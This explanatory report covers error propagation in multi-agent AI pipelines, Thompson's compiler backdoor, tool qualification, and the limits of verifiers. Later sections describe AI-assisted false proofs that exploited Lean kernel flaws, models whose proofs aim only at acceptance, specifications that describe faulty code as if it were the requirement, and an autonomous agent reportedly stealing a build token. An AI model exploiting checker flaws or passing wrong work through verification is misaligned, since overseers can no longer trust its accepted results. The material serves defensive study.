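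The errors also became harder to detect as they moved along the chain. In a separate test with agents running on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o identified 72% of the planted errors in the researcher's text but only 51% in the final report. A checker can easily compare a false cost figure with a filing. But once the analyst has turned the figure into a growth rate and the writer has attributed that growth to supply problems, the checker has to work back through both steps to find the original mistake.

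With an automatic check after each of the first three agents, 16.2% of the errors remained. The same check at the end of the chain left 58.4%, hardly fewer than no check at all. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. But the final check was at a disadvantage because it could only report errors, with no later agent to receive a correction. The checks also compared each figure with the benchmark's known answers, which a company writing a new report would not have.

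The first, second and third checks in the chain detected 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. Together they missed 23.1%, compared with the 10.6% expected if their misses had been independent, because the later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already found. In about a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the next agent removed the false figure but did not replace it with the correct one.

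### Chains in which errors shrank

Jamshidi and colleagues found that errors became less common along chains of AI agents. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics such as vaccines, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. A scoring system split the answers into single claims and rated how poorly the evidence supported each, from 0 for full support to 1 for none. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

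Of the claims followed from one agent to the next, 35.2% were corrected and 19.4% became less wrong. Another 21.3% remained as unsupported as before, and 7.3% got worse. The next agent deleted or wrongly "corrected" most of the rest, which may explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the main score improved.

Later agents in these chains had a better chance of correcting errors than those in the financial chain, because every agent received the original question and the topics were covered in the language model's training data. An agent can use that training to correct a false claim about photosynthesis, but it cannot recover an altered figure from a company filing that was in neither its training data nor its input. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that the correction rate depends on the combination of the stage, the information available to it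 and the type of error, not only on the model.

Part of the improvement also comes from differences between the models. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first answers, and Llama 3 70B's equals the average for third answers. The main experiment therefore seems to have used the models in a fixed order, with the best-scoring one last. Position mattered too. In a smaller comparison of six orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 at the end of a chain and 0.418 at the start. The study reports no results for the five- and seven-agent chains in its design.

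Using a language model to score errors can also distort such results. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) reexamined a study in which three agents planned a trip. The judging model had counted agents' reports of their teammates' mistakes as new mistakes. Scored this way, a chain whose agents point out errors could look worse than one whose agents ignore them.

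### One misled agent or a shared false source

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) compared errors that reach every agent with errors that reach only one. It tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the same false information, but by only about two to four points when just one agent received it.

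A single misled agent did little damage in these systems, where other agents could outvote or correct it. A false source shared by all agents is a common-cause failure, so adding agents offers little protection. The largest of the three models was the most accurate without planted errors, but it lost 21 to 33 points when all agents received the false information.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether measurements of single agents could predict how far errors spread through the whole system. They ran each question with and without a planted error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. From these differences they estimated how strongly each agent responds to a change in its input, then combined the estimates along the paths between agents. The predicted order of the systems, from least to most affected, had an average correlation of 0.84 with the observed order. When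 the response was estimated directly from the first input to the final output, the correlation was only 0.47. However, the method measures how much a text changes, not whether an agent corrected the error or merely reworded it.

The same measurements helped identify which component to repair. Removing some agents' instructions cut the system's accuracy to about 0.17, and each repair strategy could then restore one agent's instructions. Restoring the agent whose performance had fallen furthest beyond what the earlier agents could explain raised accuracy to about 0.31, compared with 0.32 for the intact system. This worked better than restoring the agent whose output had changed most, because that agent might only be passing on problems from an earlier one. The result comes from one fairly small model.

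### What handoffs lose

A handoff can lose information without introducing any false statement. In September 2026, Rong He, in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, modelled a hierarchy in which agents at the bottom gather findings and each agent above them summarises what it receives. If there are N findings and k levels of summary, the expected number that reach the final answer is

Y = Cᵏ × μᵏ⁻¹ × N^(1−δ).

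Here C is the chance that a single finding survives one summary (estimated at 0.571), μ is the chance that one agent's instructions lead another to work on the right task (0.939), and δ measures how much findings crowd each other out (0.34). Each extra level therefore multiplies the number of surviving findings by 0.571 × 0.939 = 0.536, a loss of almost half.

The estimate of C is the share of 550 searches returning exactly one result in which the agent that ran the search mentioned that result in its next turn. Some of the unmentioned results were probably irrelevant, so 0.571 may exaggerate the loss. The estimate also doesn't come from handoffs between agents, and a summary written for another agent could preserve more or less.

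The value of μ implies that about one brief in 16 goes off target. This estimate comes from 1,012 benchmark runs, each labeled by annotators for whether agents misunderstood each other at some point. The rate per brief had to be inferred from how quickly runs with misunderstandings became more common as the number of handoffs increased, and nearly all the evidence for that increase comes from one software framework. A run that goes wrong also tends to repeat steps, which adds handoffs, so the true rate may be lower than one in 16. If this estimate were right and briefs failed independently, ten briefs would all stay on target only 53% of the time.

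These losses also make correction harder. A later agent can question a false figure, but it is unlikely to notice a missing finding unless it can check the sources. In ten of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a managing agent had given its team a garbled or different task, so the team could check its work carefully and still answer the wrong question.

Hierarchies have a compensating advantage, according to He, because the top agent has less to take in. That agent keeps its information for the whole task, so any error that reaches it can affect everything that follows. A single agent would have to take in all 10,000 findings, whereas the top agent of a two-level hierarchy would receive only 100 summaries. When the model counts both effects, the best number of levels is usually two or three. But the model treats any error at the top as a total failure, which He acknowledges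 is too harsh.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), by Yubin Kim, Ken Gu and colleagues, also found an advantage in central coordination. It compared independent agents, whose results are combined without discussion, with agents whose work passes through a coordinator. Relative to a single agent, errors grew 17.2-fold with independent agents and 4.4-fold with a coordinator, which can compare and question results before they reach the final answer. These factors cannot simply be ratios of failed tasks, since a failure rate above 6% cannot rise 17-fold. The order of the two arrangements is therefore more informative than the size of the gap. The study covered 180 configurations, and its statistical model accounted for only 37% of the variation in performance.

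### Failures at the boundaries between components

Some errors arise when two components that work separately are incompatible. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, describe a company whose search system compared questions and documents by turning both into lists of numbers. After a scheduled update, a newer model converted the documents while the old one still converted the questions. The system kept returning documents, but most were irrelevant, and a language model wrote fluent answers from them. Every automatic health check passed, and nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later.

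Paul and Nandy collected 150 incidents of this general kind, 97 from public reports and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised reports by a small number of organisations. To qualify, an incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or trigger an emergency call. The collection is useful as a list of what can go wrong, but it cannot show how common boundary failures are because it excludes single-component failures and failures that went unnoticed or unexplained. The average detection time of 4.2 days for silent failures likewise covers only those that someone eventually detected.

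Paul and Nandy also built a test system with six components and planted 23 kinds of fault in it, with 100 trials of each. A fault spread to 3.8 components on average without protection, and to 0.4 when the system automatically cut off a component after repeated errors. Checks on intermediate results caught 73% of silent declines in quality. The faults came from their own list and the test used only one system, so the protection might work less well against unfamiliar faults.

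Checking an output's format is not enough to catch errors. In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (August 2026), Rahman tested one model, GLM-5.2, on 60 cases based on consumer complaints. Each case had a complete version and three damaged versions, in which the evidence was shortened, partly missing or contradictory. The model made a decision, audited it, and then tried to resolve any problem in a final escalation stage. Its outputs were in the required format 42% to 52% of the time with complete evidence and 53% to 88% of the time with damaged evidence, so a check of format alone would have rated the damaged cases higher.

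The audit detected the damage in all 141 of its correctly formatted outputs for damaged cases. The escalation stage recovered none of the 112 cases for which its output was correctly formatted. This shows again that detection and correction are separate abilities, but the failure to recover cases is unsurprising, since a model cannot restore evidence it cannot look up. Success was also measured by the model's own rating of whether a result was valid. A model that detects inadequate evidence and does not rate its answer as valid may be working correctly.

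The software that connects the agents can fail too. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of one system and found that 26 had ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human labellers had blamed a different agent for 21 of the 25 failures, most often the one that browsed the web. A developer who relied on those labels would have tried to improve the web-browsing agent, but this would not have stopped the filter from ending the runs.

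## Whether a final checker can carry the trust of the whole toolchain

The ordinary stages of an AI toolchain often pass on errors from earlier stages, so a company might put one strict check at the end and let untrusted models do everything before it. The best-known argument about the limits of such a check is more than 40 years old and concerns a compiler.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how to put a secret password into a computer system without leaving any trace in its source code. He first altered the C compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password of his choice. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made a second change. Whenever the altered compiler compiled a C compiler, it added both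 changes to the new compiler.

After compiling the compiler once in this way, Thompson could delete both changes from its source code. The source code of the login program and the compiler was then clean. But the installed compiler still inserted the password, and it would pass both changes to every later version it compiled.

The trick works because programmers write the C compiler in C and compile each version with the previous one. A compiled program can therefore contain information that is no longer in its source code. In Thompson's harmless example, a programmer writes the number for the vertical tab character, 11, into the compiler's source code once. After that version is compiled and installed, the source code can use the tab's symbol instead, because the installed compiler already contains the number.

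Thompson concluded that no amount of source code checking can protect against an untrusted compiler. The same attack could hide in an assembler, a program loader or a processor's microcode, and it would be harder to detect at lower levels.

The trusted base of a guarantee is the set of parts that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not check. For a review of source code, the trusted base includes the compiler. Testing the compiled program reduces dependence on the compiler but adds the testing equipment to the trusted base.

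David A. Wheeler later developed a test for Thompson's attack. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile that code again. If no one has tampered with the suspect compiler and compilation is repeatable, the final program matches the suspect compiler bit for bit. A mismatch suggests tampering, but the test would miss a back door that both compilers contain.

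*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents that work on each other's output. A developer who approves one agent's design and never rereads it still depends on that agent through all the code other agents write from that design. The paper classifies such dependence but has no data on how often it causes harm.

### What a strict last check achieves

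A final checker is useful because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq depend on this. People or models may need years to find a proof, but the proof assistant breaks it into simple steps, and its kernel, a comparatively small program, checks that each step follows. If the kernel never accepts a bad proof, any proof it accepts can be fully trusted no matter how it was found, even if it came from a language model that is usually wrong.

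Real checkers sometimes do accept wrong results. Suppose a share f of the results that reach a checker are wrong. If the checker accepts a wrong result with probability m and a right one with probability a, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

fm / (fm + (1 − f)a).

For example, the crossing company's checker might accept one in 1,000 faulty programs and every correct one. If 10% of the programs it receives are faulty, about one accepted program in 9,000 is faulty. If 90% are faulty, the figure is about one in 110, and if 99.9% are faulty, it is about one in two.

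The earlier stages therefore still matter unless the checker is perfect. They matter most when a model makes thousands of attempts at a task it can't do, because almost everything that reaches the checker is wrong. In the extreme case, where a model searches for a proof of a false statement, every proof it submits is wrong. If one passes, the checker must have a flaw, even if that flaw rarely affects other proofs.

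### Tool qualification in cars and aircraft

Safety standards also cover what happens after a tool makes a mistake. Tool qualification is the evidence a standard requires before engineers may rely on a tool's output. Under ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, engineers first assign each tool an impact level. TI1 means a malfunction could neither introduce nor fail to detect an error in a safety-related product, and TI2 applies otherwise. Engineers then rate their confidence that their process will prevent or detect the tool's errors. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers all other cases.

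The two ratings determine a tool confidence level, or TCL. A tool with impact TI1 always gets TCL1. A tool with impact TI2 gets TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3, with the same number as its detection rating. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* explains that tools at TCL2 and TCL3 need qualification, but those at TCL1 do not. The standard offers four qualification methods: a record of successful use, an assessment of how the maker developed the tool, validation of the tool itself, and development of the tool to a safety standard. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* points out that the rating depends on how a project uses the tool. One project may therefore have to qualify a tool that another can use without qualifying it.

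Under this scheme, the crossing company's code model would have impact TI2. If nothing checked its output, it would get TD3 and therefore TCL3. A sufficiently thorough check of every program would give the model TD1, and it would then need no qualification. But the checker could fail to detect an error, so it would have impact TI2 too. If no later step checked its results, the checker would get TCL3 and need qualification instead of the model.

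The aviation standard DO-330 grades tools from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The grade depends on what the tool does and on how much harm the aircraft's software could cause. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, a code generator needs TQL-1 if nobody verifies its output. A tool that can only fail to detect errors needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if engineers also use its results to justify skipping other checks. According to *Tool Qualification Across Standards*, a code generator may need no qualification if people review its output line by line and document the review.

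DO-330 sets much less strict requirements for a checker than for an unchecked generator. This makes sense if the generator is usually right, since harm then requires the generator to make a rare mistake and the checker to miss it. The looser requirements are less reassuring for a language model that gets one program in ten wrong, because the checker's misses would do harm far more often.

### Why language models are hard to qualify

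Qualifying a tool assumes that it won't change. Under ISO 26262, a record of successful use counts only for the version that was used, and a provider may replace a language model several times a year. A company could keep the same version by running a model with downloadable weights and never updating it, but it would miss the improvements in later models.

The other methods don't fit much better. Validating a tool requires a statement of what it should do, and "write correct code for any specification" is too broad to test thoroughly. A language model can also produce different programs from the same request. The remaining two methods examine how the maker built the tool, and nobody trains a language model by implementing and verifying a list of requirements one at a time.

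Researchers who have considered the problem tend to give models a supporting role. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) calls it an unacceptable risk for language models to produce certification evidence by themselves, because they may invent content. It proposes that models draft documents from a database that links each requirement to its implementation, its tests and the relevant clause of ISO 26262. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Isaku and colleagues, 2025) lists safety and certification as unsolved challenges for every phase of development.

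These are researchers' proposals, not rules. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 predates useful code-writing models, so companies have to fit these models into its general scheme for tools. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, mainly concerns AI that runs inside a vehicle rather than AI that writes the vehicle's conventional software. For now, the most practical option under ISO 26262 is to treat the model as untrusted and qualify whatever checks its output.

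### Where verified software has failed

The strongest check is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Three investigations looked for faults in software that came with such proofs, and each found them almost entirely outside the proved parts.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at least once.

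One of those compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in the front end, which reads the source code and was unproved at the time. Two more bugs came from CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, which didn't limit the size of one number. As a result, CompCert could produce an instruction that doesn't exist, but the next tool in the chain rejected it.

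Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code errors in the proved middle part of CompCert after testing it for about six years of processor time. The same method had found 49 bugs in the corresponding part of GCC, a widely used compiler, and 75 in LLVM's. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proofs to cover more of the front end. A reply to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* describes later tests in which Csmith found cases that CompCert's developers had missed, but these made the compiler stop with an error instead of producing wrong code.

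*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, Verdi's server assumed that a single read from the network would return a whole request, and it crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Two bugs were in specifications. The other three were in the verification tools, and two of those could cause an incorrect program to pass verification.

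Fonseca and colleagues found no such errors in the verified protocols in more than eight months of work, which included a deliberate search for them, whereas mature systems without proofs have many. The faulty connecting parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code, compared with 20,000 to 54,000 for each whole system, so they are a good place to concentrate tests. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test these parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. But they studied only three research prototypes and focused on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed faults in operating systems or in the provers.

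The most recent of the three tests, in April 2026, involved lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attack on the program by another agent, Claude. The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not stop looking for bugs after seeing that the code was verified.

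Claude ran 16 automatic testing programs for about 19 hours and made 105,823,818 attempts with altered input files. It found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To reserve memory for n bytes of data, the runtime added 24 to n. If n was close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to a tiny value. The program then reserved about 23 bytes and tried to read a huge amount of data into them. A crafted 156-byte file could trigger this.

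Claude also found that lean-zip crashed on an archive that listed a false, enormous file size. Nobody had proved anything about the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers. The ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the actual file and handles the same archive without trouble.

The verified code's clean record is impressive, but the proofs may not be the only reason for it. Lean's design prevents many memory faults in any program, even one without theorems. The theorem about compression is also weaker than it appears, since a program that left all data unchanged would satisfy it.

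### False proofs in Rocq and Lean

All such guarantees assume that the proof checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. In 2026, AI models proved to be good at finding cases where this assumption fails. People working with AI found the first group of flaws, seven in total, in Rocq (formerly Coq), the proof assistant used for CompCert and Verdi. Rocq's separate checker for finished proofs reuses much of the kernel's code, so it may have the same flaws.

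On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to fake a proof. The flaw didn't affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be faked.

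Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, a famous open problem, is that a number will always reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was wrong. According to Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel dropped a certain kind of unused parameter in definitions without checking it, so an invalid expression could go undetected there. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. The developers had a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that this flaw did work against comparator.

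Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, even though nanoda checked the parameter that Lean's kernel ignored. The version of nanoda in use was a week old and had a separate bug, and the disproof contained a hidden expression constructed to exploit it. Nanoda's bug was fixed only a week before Gopinathan reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as Lean's kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

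Lean's developers fixed three more flaws in August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models, and the Lean Language Reference describes them in its September release notes, *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

- **Stored comparisons.** The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equivalent, and its test sometimes fails to recognise that they are. The kernel stored successful comparisons in groups, so its answer about one pair could depend on which pairs it had compared before. A crafted input used this inconsistency to make the kernel generate a faulty rule of inference.
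- **Propositions and data.** Lean doesn't let a proof reveal certain kinds of data, because this could lead to contradictions. To enforce this, the kernel must recognise which expressions are propositions. When it couldn't work out an expression's type, it treated the expression as data instead of rejecting it, which bypassed the rule.
- **An overflowing counter.** Lean's runtime counts how many references point to each object in memory. An input with more than two billion references to one object made the counter wrap around and corrupted the object. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this could lead to a false proof.

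Independent checkers would have stopped some of these false proofs but not others.

| Flaw in Lean | Other checkers that accepted the proof or had the flaw | Other checkers that rejected the proof or lacked the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | An old version of nanoda, through a separate bug; lean4lean | Current nanoda |
| Stored comparisons | None reported | nanoda, lean-inductive-models |
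| Propositions and data | nanoda | lean4lean, as far as Lean's developers know |
| Overflowing counter | None reported | nanoda and others that don't use Lean's runtime |

Running up-to-date copies of nanoda and lean4lean together would have stopped all four, because each flaw was absent from at least one of them. But both checkers have shared flaws with the official kernel, as Eckhardt and Lee's work on separately written programs would suggest. Lean's developers also warn that a single proof can exploit unrelated bugs in several checkers at once, as the Collatz proof did.

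The trusted base also includes software below the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) notes that older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, have bugs that could cause Lean to produce incorrect results. Lean now requires a newer version. GMP also depends on a compiler, and Yang and colleagues quoted a warning on GMP's website that most problems with compiling the library came from compilers.

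Users can also enlarge the trusted base themselves, for example by using Lean's native_decide command, which accepts the results of compiled code as if they were proved. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* used this command with a function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely distant position in the text, Lean's logical definition of the function gave an empty result, while the compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two results produced a contradiction, which was then used to "prove" Fermat's theorem. The kernel was not at fault. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list for this one included the assumption that native_decide had added.

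### Why ordinary proofs are still sound

These flaws are no reason to doubt ordinary checked proofs. Mathematicians' mistakes are usually missing cases or theorems applied where their conditions don't hold, and the kernel still rejects those steps. The flaws required very strange input. For the Collatz disproof, a program had to send a definition directly to the kernel, because Lean's normal front end would have caught the invalid expression. Nobody would accidentally create more than two billion references to one object in the way needed to produce a false theorem.

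Lean's developers say the three later flaws matter only to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* rates the Collatz flaw as a medium security risk. People have also found soundness bugs in the proof assistant Isabelle and many other provers, as Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's original author, points out in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*.

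A finished proof is also easy to check again. After a flaw in the kernel is fixed, anyone can run an old proof through the corrected kernel and other checkers, and a proof that relied on the flaw will fail. If a crossing controller's test equipment turns out to have been faulty, the user can't rerun the controller's past operation.

Proofs from an AI model need more care if the model's only goal was to get them accepted. Such a model may try thousands of strange constructions, and one of them could exploit a flaw in the checker even if nobody meant to deceive. Using a current version of Lean, running a second checker and reviewing the list of assumptions provide good protection.

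### A correct proof of the wrong statement

No proof checker can tell whether a theorem states what its author meant. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a verifier will correctly prove that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

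If a model writes the specification after seeing the code, it may just describe what the code does. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this with 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them wrong. They gave three models each program and its written requirement, without saying whether the program was correct. Each model wrote a formal specification, and a verifier then tried to prove that the program met it. If the program is wrong, a specification faithful to the requirement should make this proof fail.

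GPT-5.4-mini wrote a valid specification that the researchers could classify as faithful for only 24.6% of the wrong programs, and the stronger GPT-5.5 did so for 26.0%. GPT-5.5 wrote far more specifications that the verifier could read, but 42% of these were too complex or slow for the researchers' tests, so its true share may be higher. The classification was only moderately reliable, agreeing with human judgement at a kappa of 0.51 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

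The most dangerous outcome is a wrong program that passes. This happened for 33 of the 903 wrong programs (3.7%) with GPT-5.5 and 83 (9.2%) with GPT-5.4-mini. In most of these cases, the specification described the program's faulty behaviour as if it were the requirement. In the rest, the specification was too weak to expose the fault.

Correct programs often failed too. With GPT-5.5, only 126 of 500 passed. If the crossing company's code model got one program in ten wrong and these rates applied, then by the formula above, 1.6% of the accepted programs would be wrong. That is much better than 10%, but the company would need another way to approve three-quarters of its correct programs.

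Faithful specifications can also be harder to prove. One requirement defined a growing diamond shape step by step, and the program computed its size with a short formula. When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it copied the formula into the specification, and the proof was immediate. When it also saw the requirement, it wrote a step-by-step definition closer to the original, but the verifier couldn't show that this definition agreed with the formula. Across the three models, 22.7% of specifications for correct programs passed when the models saw only the code, compared with 18.5% when they also saw the requirement. A developer who judged models by how often their proofs succeeded would therefore favour specifications that follow the code.

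When the models could revise their specifications after feedback from the verifier, the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification rose from 25.0% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.5, however, revision left slightly fewer faithful specifications, perhaps because a failed proof can lead a model to change a correct specification to match faulty code.

It may be easier to check a specification than to write one. Amster and colleagues collected 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement in four languages and tested whether models could tell which pairs matched. Most of the mismatches came from deliberate changes, so about a third of the collection consisted of statements rewritten without changing their meaning, to prevent models from scoring well by spotting altered text. All 182 mismatched pairs in Dafny, a language for writing programs with proofs, passed verification, but this was a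 condition for including them and doesn't show how common such specifications are.

Their method, claimcheck, uses two models. The first translates the formal statement into plain English without seeing the requirement, so the requirement can't influence the translation. The second compares the translation with the requirement. Amster and colleagues scored each method by averaging the share of matching pairs it accepted and the share of mismatched pairs it flagged. A single model that saw both the statement and the requirement scored 80% to 84%, depending on the language, while claimcheck scored 88% to 93%.

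Part of this gain came from a list of harmless rewrites and common mistakes that claimcheck gives to the second model. With the same list, the single model came within four to six points of claimcheck. On Lean statements, it flagged 95.9% of the mismatches, compared with 88.4% for claimcheck, but it rejected many more correct statements. A variant of claimcheck that also showed the second model the formal statement gave almost no advantage when that model was the strongest one tested.

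On Dafny, claimcheck flagged 94.5% of the mismatched specifications and accepted 91.7% of the matching ones. Suppose it performed equally well at the crossing company, where 50 of every 1,000 specifications are faulty. It would flag 47 of the faulty ones and wrongly flag 79 of the others. If an engineer then resolved every flagged case correctly, about three faulty specifications would remain and, with the 99.9% code checker in place, the toolchain's reliability would rise from 0.950 to 0.997. The actual gain could be smaller because the Dafny specifications were for short textbook programs, and their planted mistakes may be easier to detect than the ones models make.

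This method could catch the wrong gate timing at the crossing, because the plain-English translation would differ from the requirement. But if the requirement itself lacked a necessary rule, as with the Mars Polar Lander's landing legs, the translation would match it and the omission would remain.

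## What changes when an attacker chooses the target

Each component fails by accident at its own rate, but an attacker looks for the component that is easiest to take over. This changes which component is most worth improving and makes a low failure rate less reassuring.

### The cheapest way in

Suppose the crossing company sends software updates to controllers already in service. Each update depends on a software library, a build server and the account that publishes the update. An attacker who takes over any one of them can send out a harmful update. Taking over the library would cost $1,000,000, the build server $300,000 and the account $20,000. Each component also goes wrong by accident in 1% of updates, independently of the others. The table shows what happens if the company improves one component so that it goes wrong by accident half as often and costs twice as much to take over.

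| Component improved | Chance of an accidental failure | Cost of the cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.97% | $20,000 |
| Library | 2.48% | $20,000 |
| Build server | 2.48% | $20,000 |
| Publishing account | 2.48% | $40,000 |

All three improvements prevent equally many accidents, but only the last makes an attack more expensive. If component i costs cᵢ to take over and any one component is enough, the cheapest attack costs

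C = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

Even spending on the account helps only until it costs $300,000 to take over, because attackers would then turn to the build server.

When an attack requires compromising several components, the costs add up. If a second employee had to approve each update, and that employee's account cost another $50,000 to take over, an attack through the accounts would cost $70,000. In general, an attacker looks for the minimal cut set with the lowest total cost. But the costs don't add up if one method works against both accounts, for example if both employees log in on the same laptop.

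This reasoning assumes a single attacker who knows how hard each component is to compromise. Real attackers have different skills and access, and an employee who maintains the build server might find it easier to corrupt than the account. Improving a component that most attackers would ignore can therefore still stop others.

Attackers can also choose the input. Suppose a checker misses one faulty program in 1,000, and an attacker has a copy of the checker. The attacker can generate faulty programs until one passes, and at least one of 3,000 independent attempts would pass with 95% probability. The false proofs constructed to exploit flaws in Lean worked even though its kernel is almost never wrong about ordinary proofs. In the Swiss cheese model, an attacker searches for a path through the holes instead of waiting for them to line up by chance.

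### Who pays for protection

Components often belong to different organisations, each of which decides how much to spend on security. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that people's incentive to contribute to a shared good depends on how their contributions combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), applied this to computer systems and compared them to a city's defences. In the total-effort case, the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' total work. In the weakest-link case, protection depends on the lowest point of the wall, and therefore on the builder who did the least. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

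A small calculation shows who underinvests in each case. Suppose a successful attack would cost one company $20 million and another $2 million. Their shared protection works with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the sum, minimum or maximum of their spending, in millions of dollars. Each company spends more only while an extra dollar cuts its expected losses by at least a dollar.

| Protection depends on | Spending by the first company | Spending by the second company | Chance that protection works | Chance if they minimised their joint costs |
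|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | $3.0 million | Nothing | 95% | 95.5% |
| Best effort | $3.0 million | Nothing | 95% | 95.5% |
| Least effort | $0.69 million | $0.69 million | 50% | 91% |

With total or best effort, the company with less to lose spends nothing and relies on the other. With least effort, that company determines the level of protection for both, because the other gains nothing by spending more than it does. The two could also settle at a lower level, even zero, since neither benefits from spending more alone. Varian considers the highest of these levels the most likely outcome.

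The first company could do better by paying for the second company's security. If each spent $2.4 million, an increase of $1.7 million, the first company's expected losses would fall by $8.2 million and the second's by only $0.8 million. The first company could therefore pay for both increases and still come out well ahead.

Long chains of suppliers make the weakest-link problem worse. Varian found that when protection costs vary, adding participants makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on total effort, but less reliable if it depends on the weakest link, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom protection is very expensive. For the weakest-link case, he proposes a negligence rule, under which a company pays for others' losses only if it took less care than required.

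Varian also considers an attacker whose effort cancels out the defender's. The attacker gives up if the cost of protection, relative to the defender's potential loss, is lower than the cost of attack, relative to the attacker's potential gain. Otherwise the defender must spend as much as possible, and the attacker keeps going. The second case can apply to a free software tool, because an attacker could gain access to thousands of organisations through it, while its maintainers would bear only part of the losses.

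### How a security scanner exposed an AI gateway

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway that connects programs to AI models from different companies. As part of its build process, its developers ran Trivy, a scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities in software. In March 2026, attackers used Trivy to reach LiteLLM. They belonged to TeamPCP, which the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) describes as targeting widely used developer and security tools. The main events, mostly from Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), an account by the company that owns Trivy, were:

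- **Late February.** An intruder exploited a wrong setting in Trivy's automated build system and stole a privileged access token. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes this step to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw.
- **1 March.** Aqua Security replaced its credentials, but some of the old access survived.
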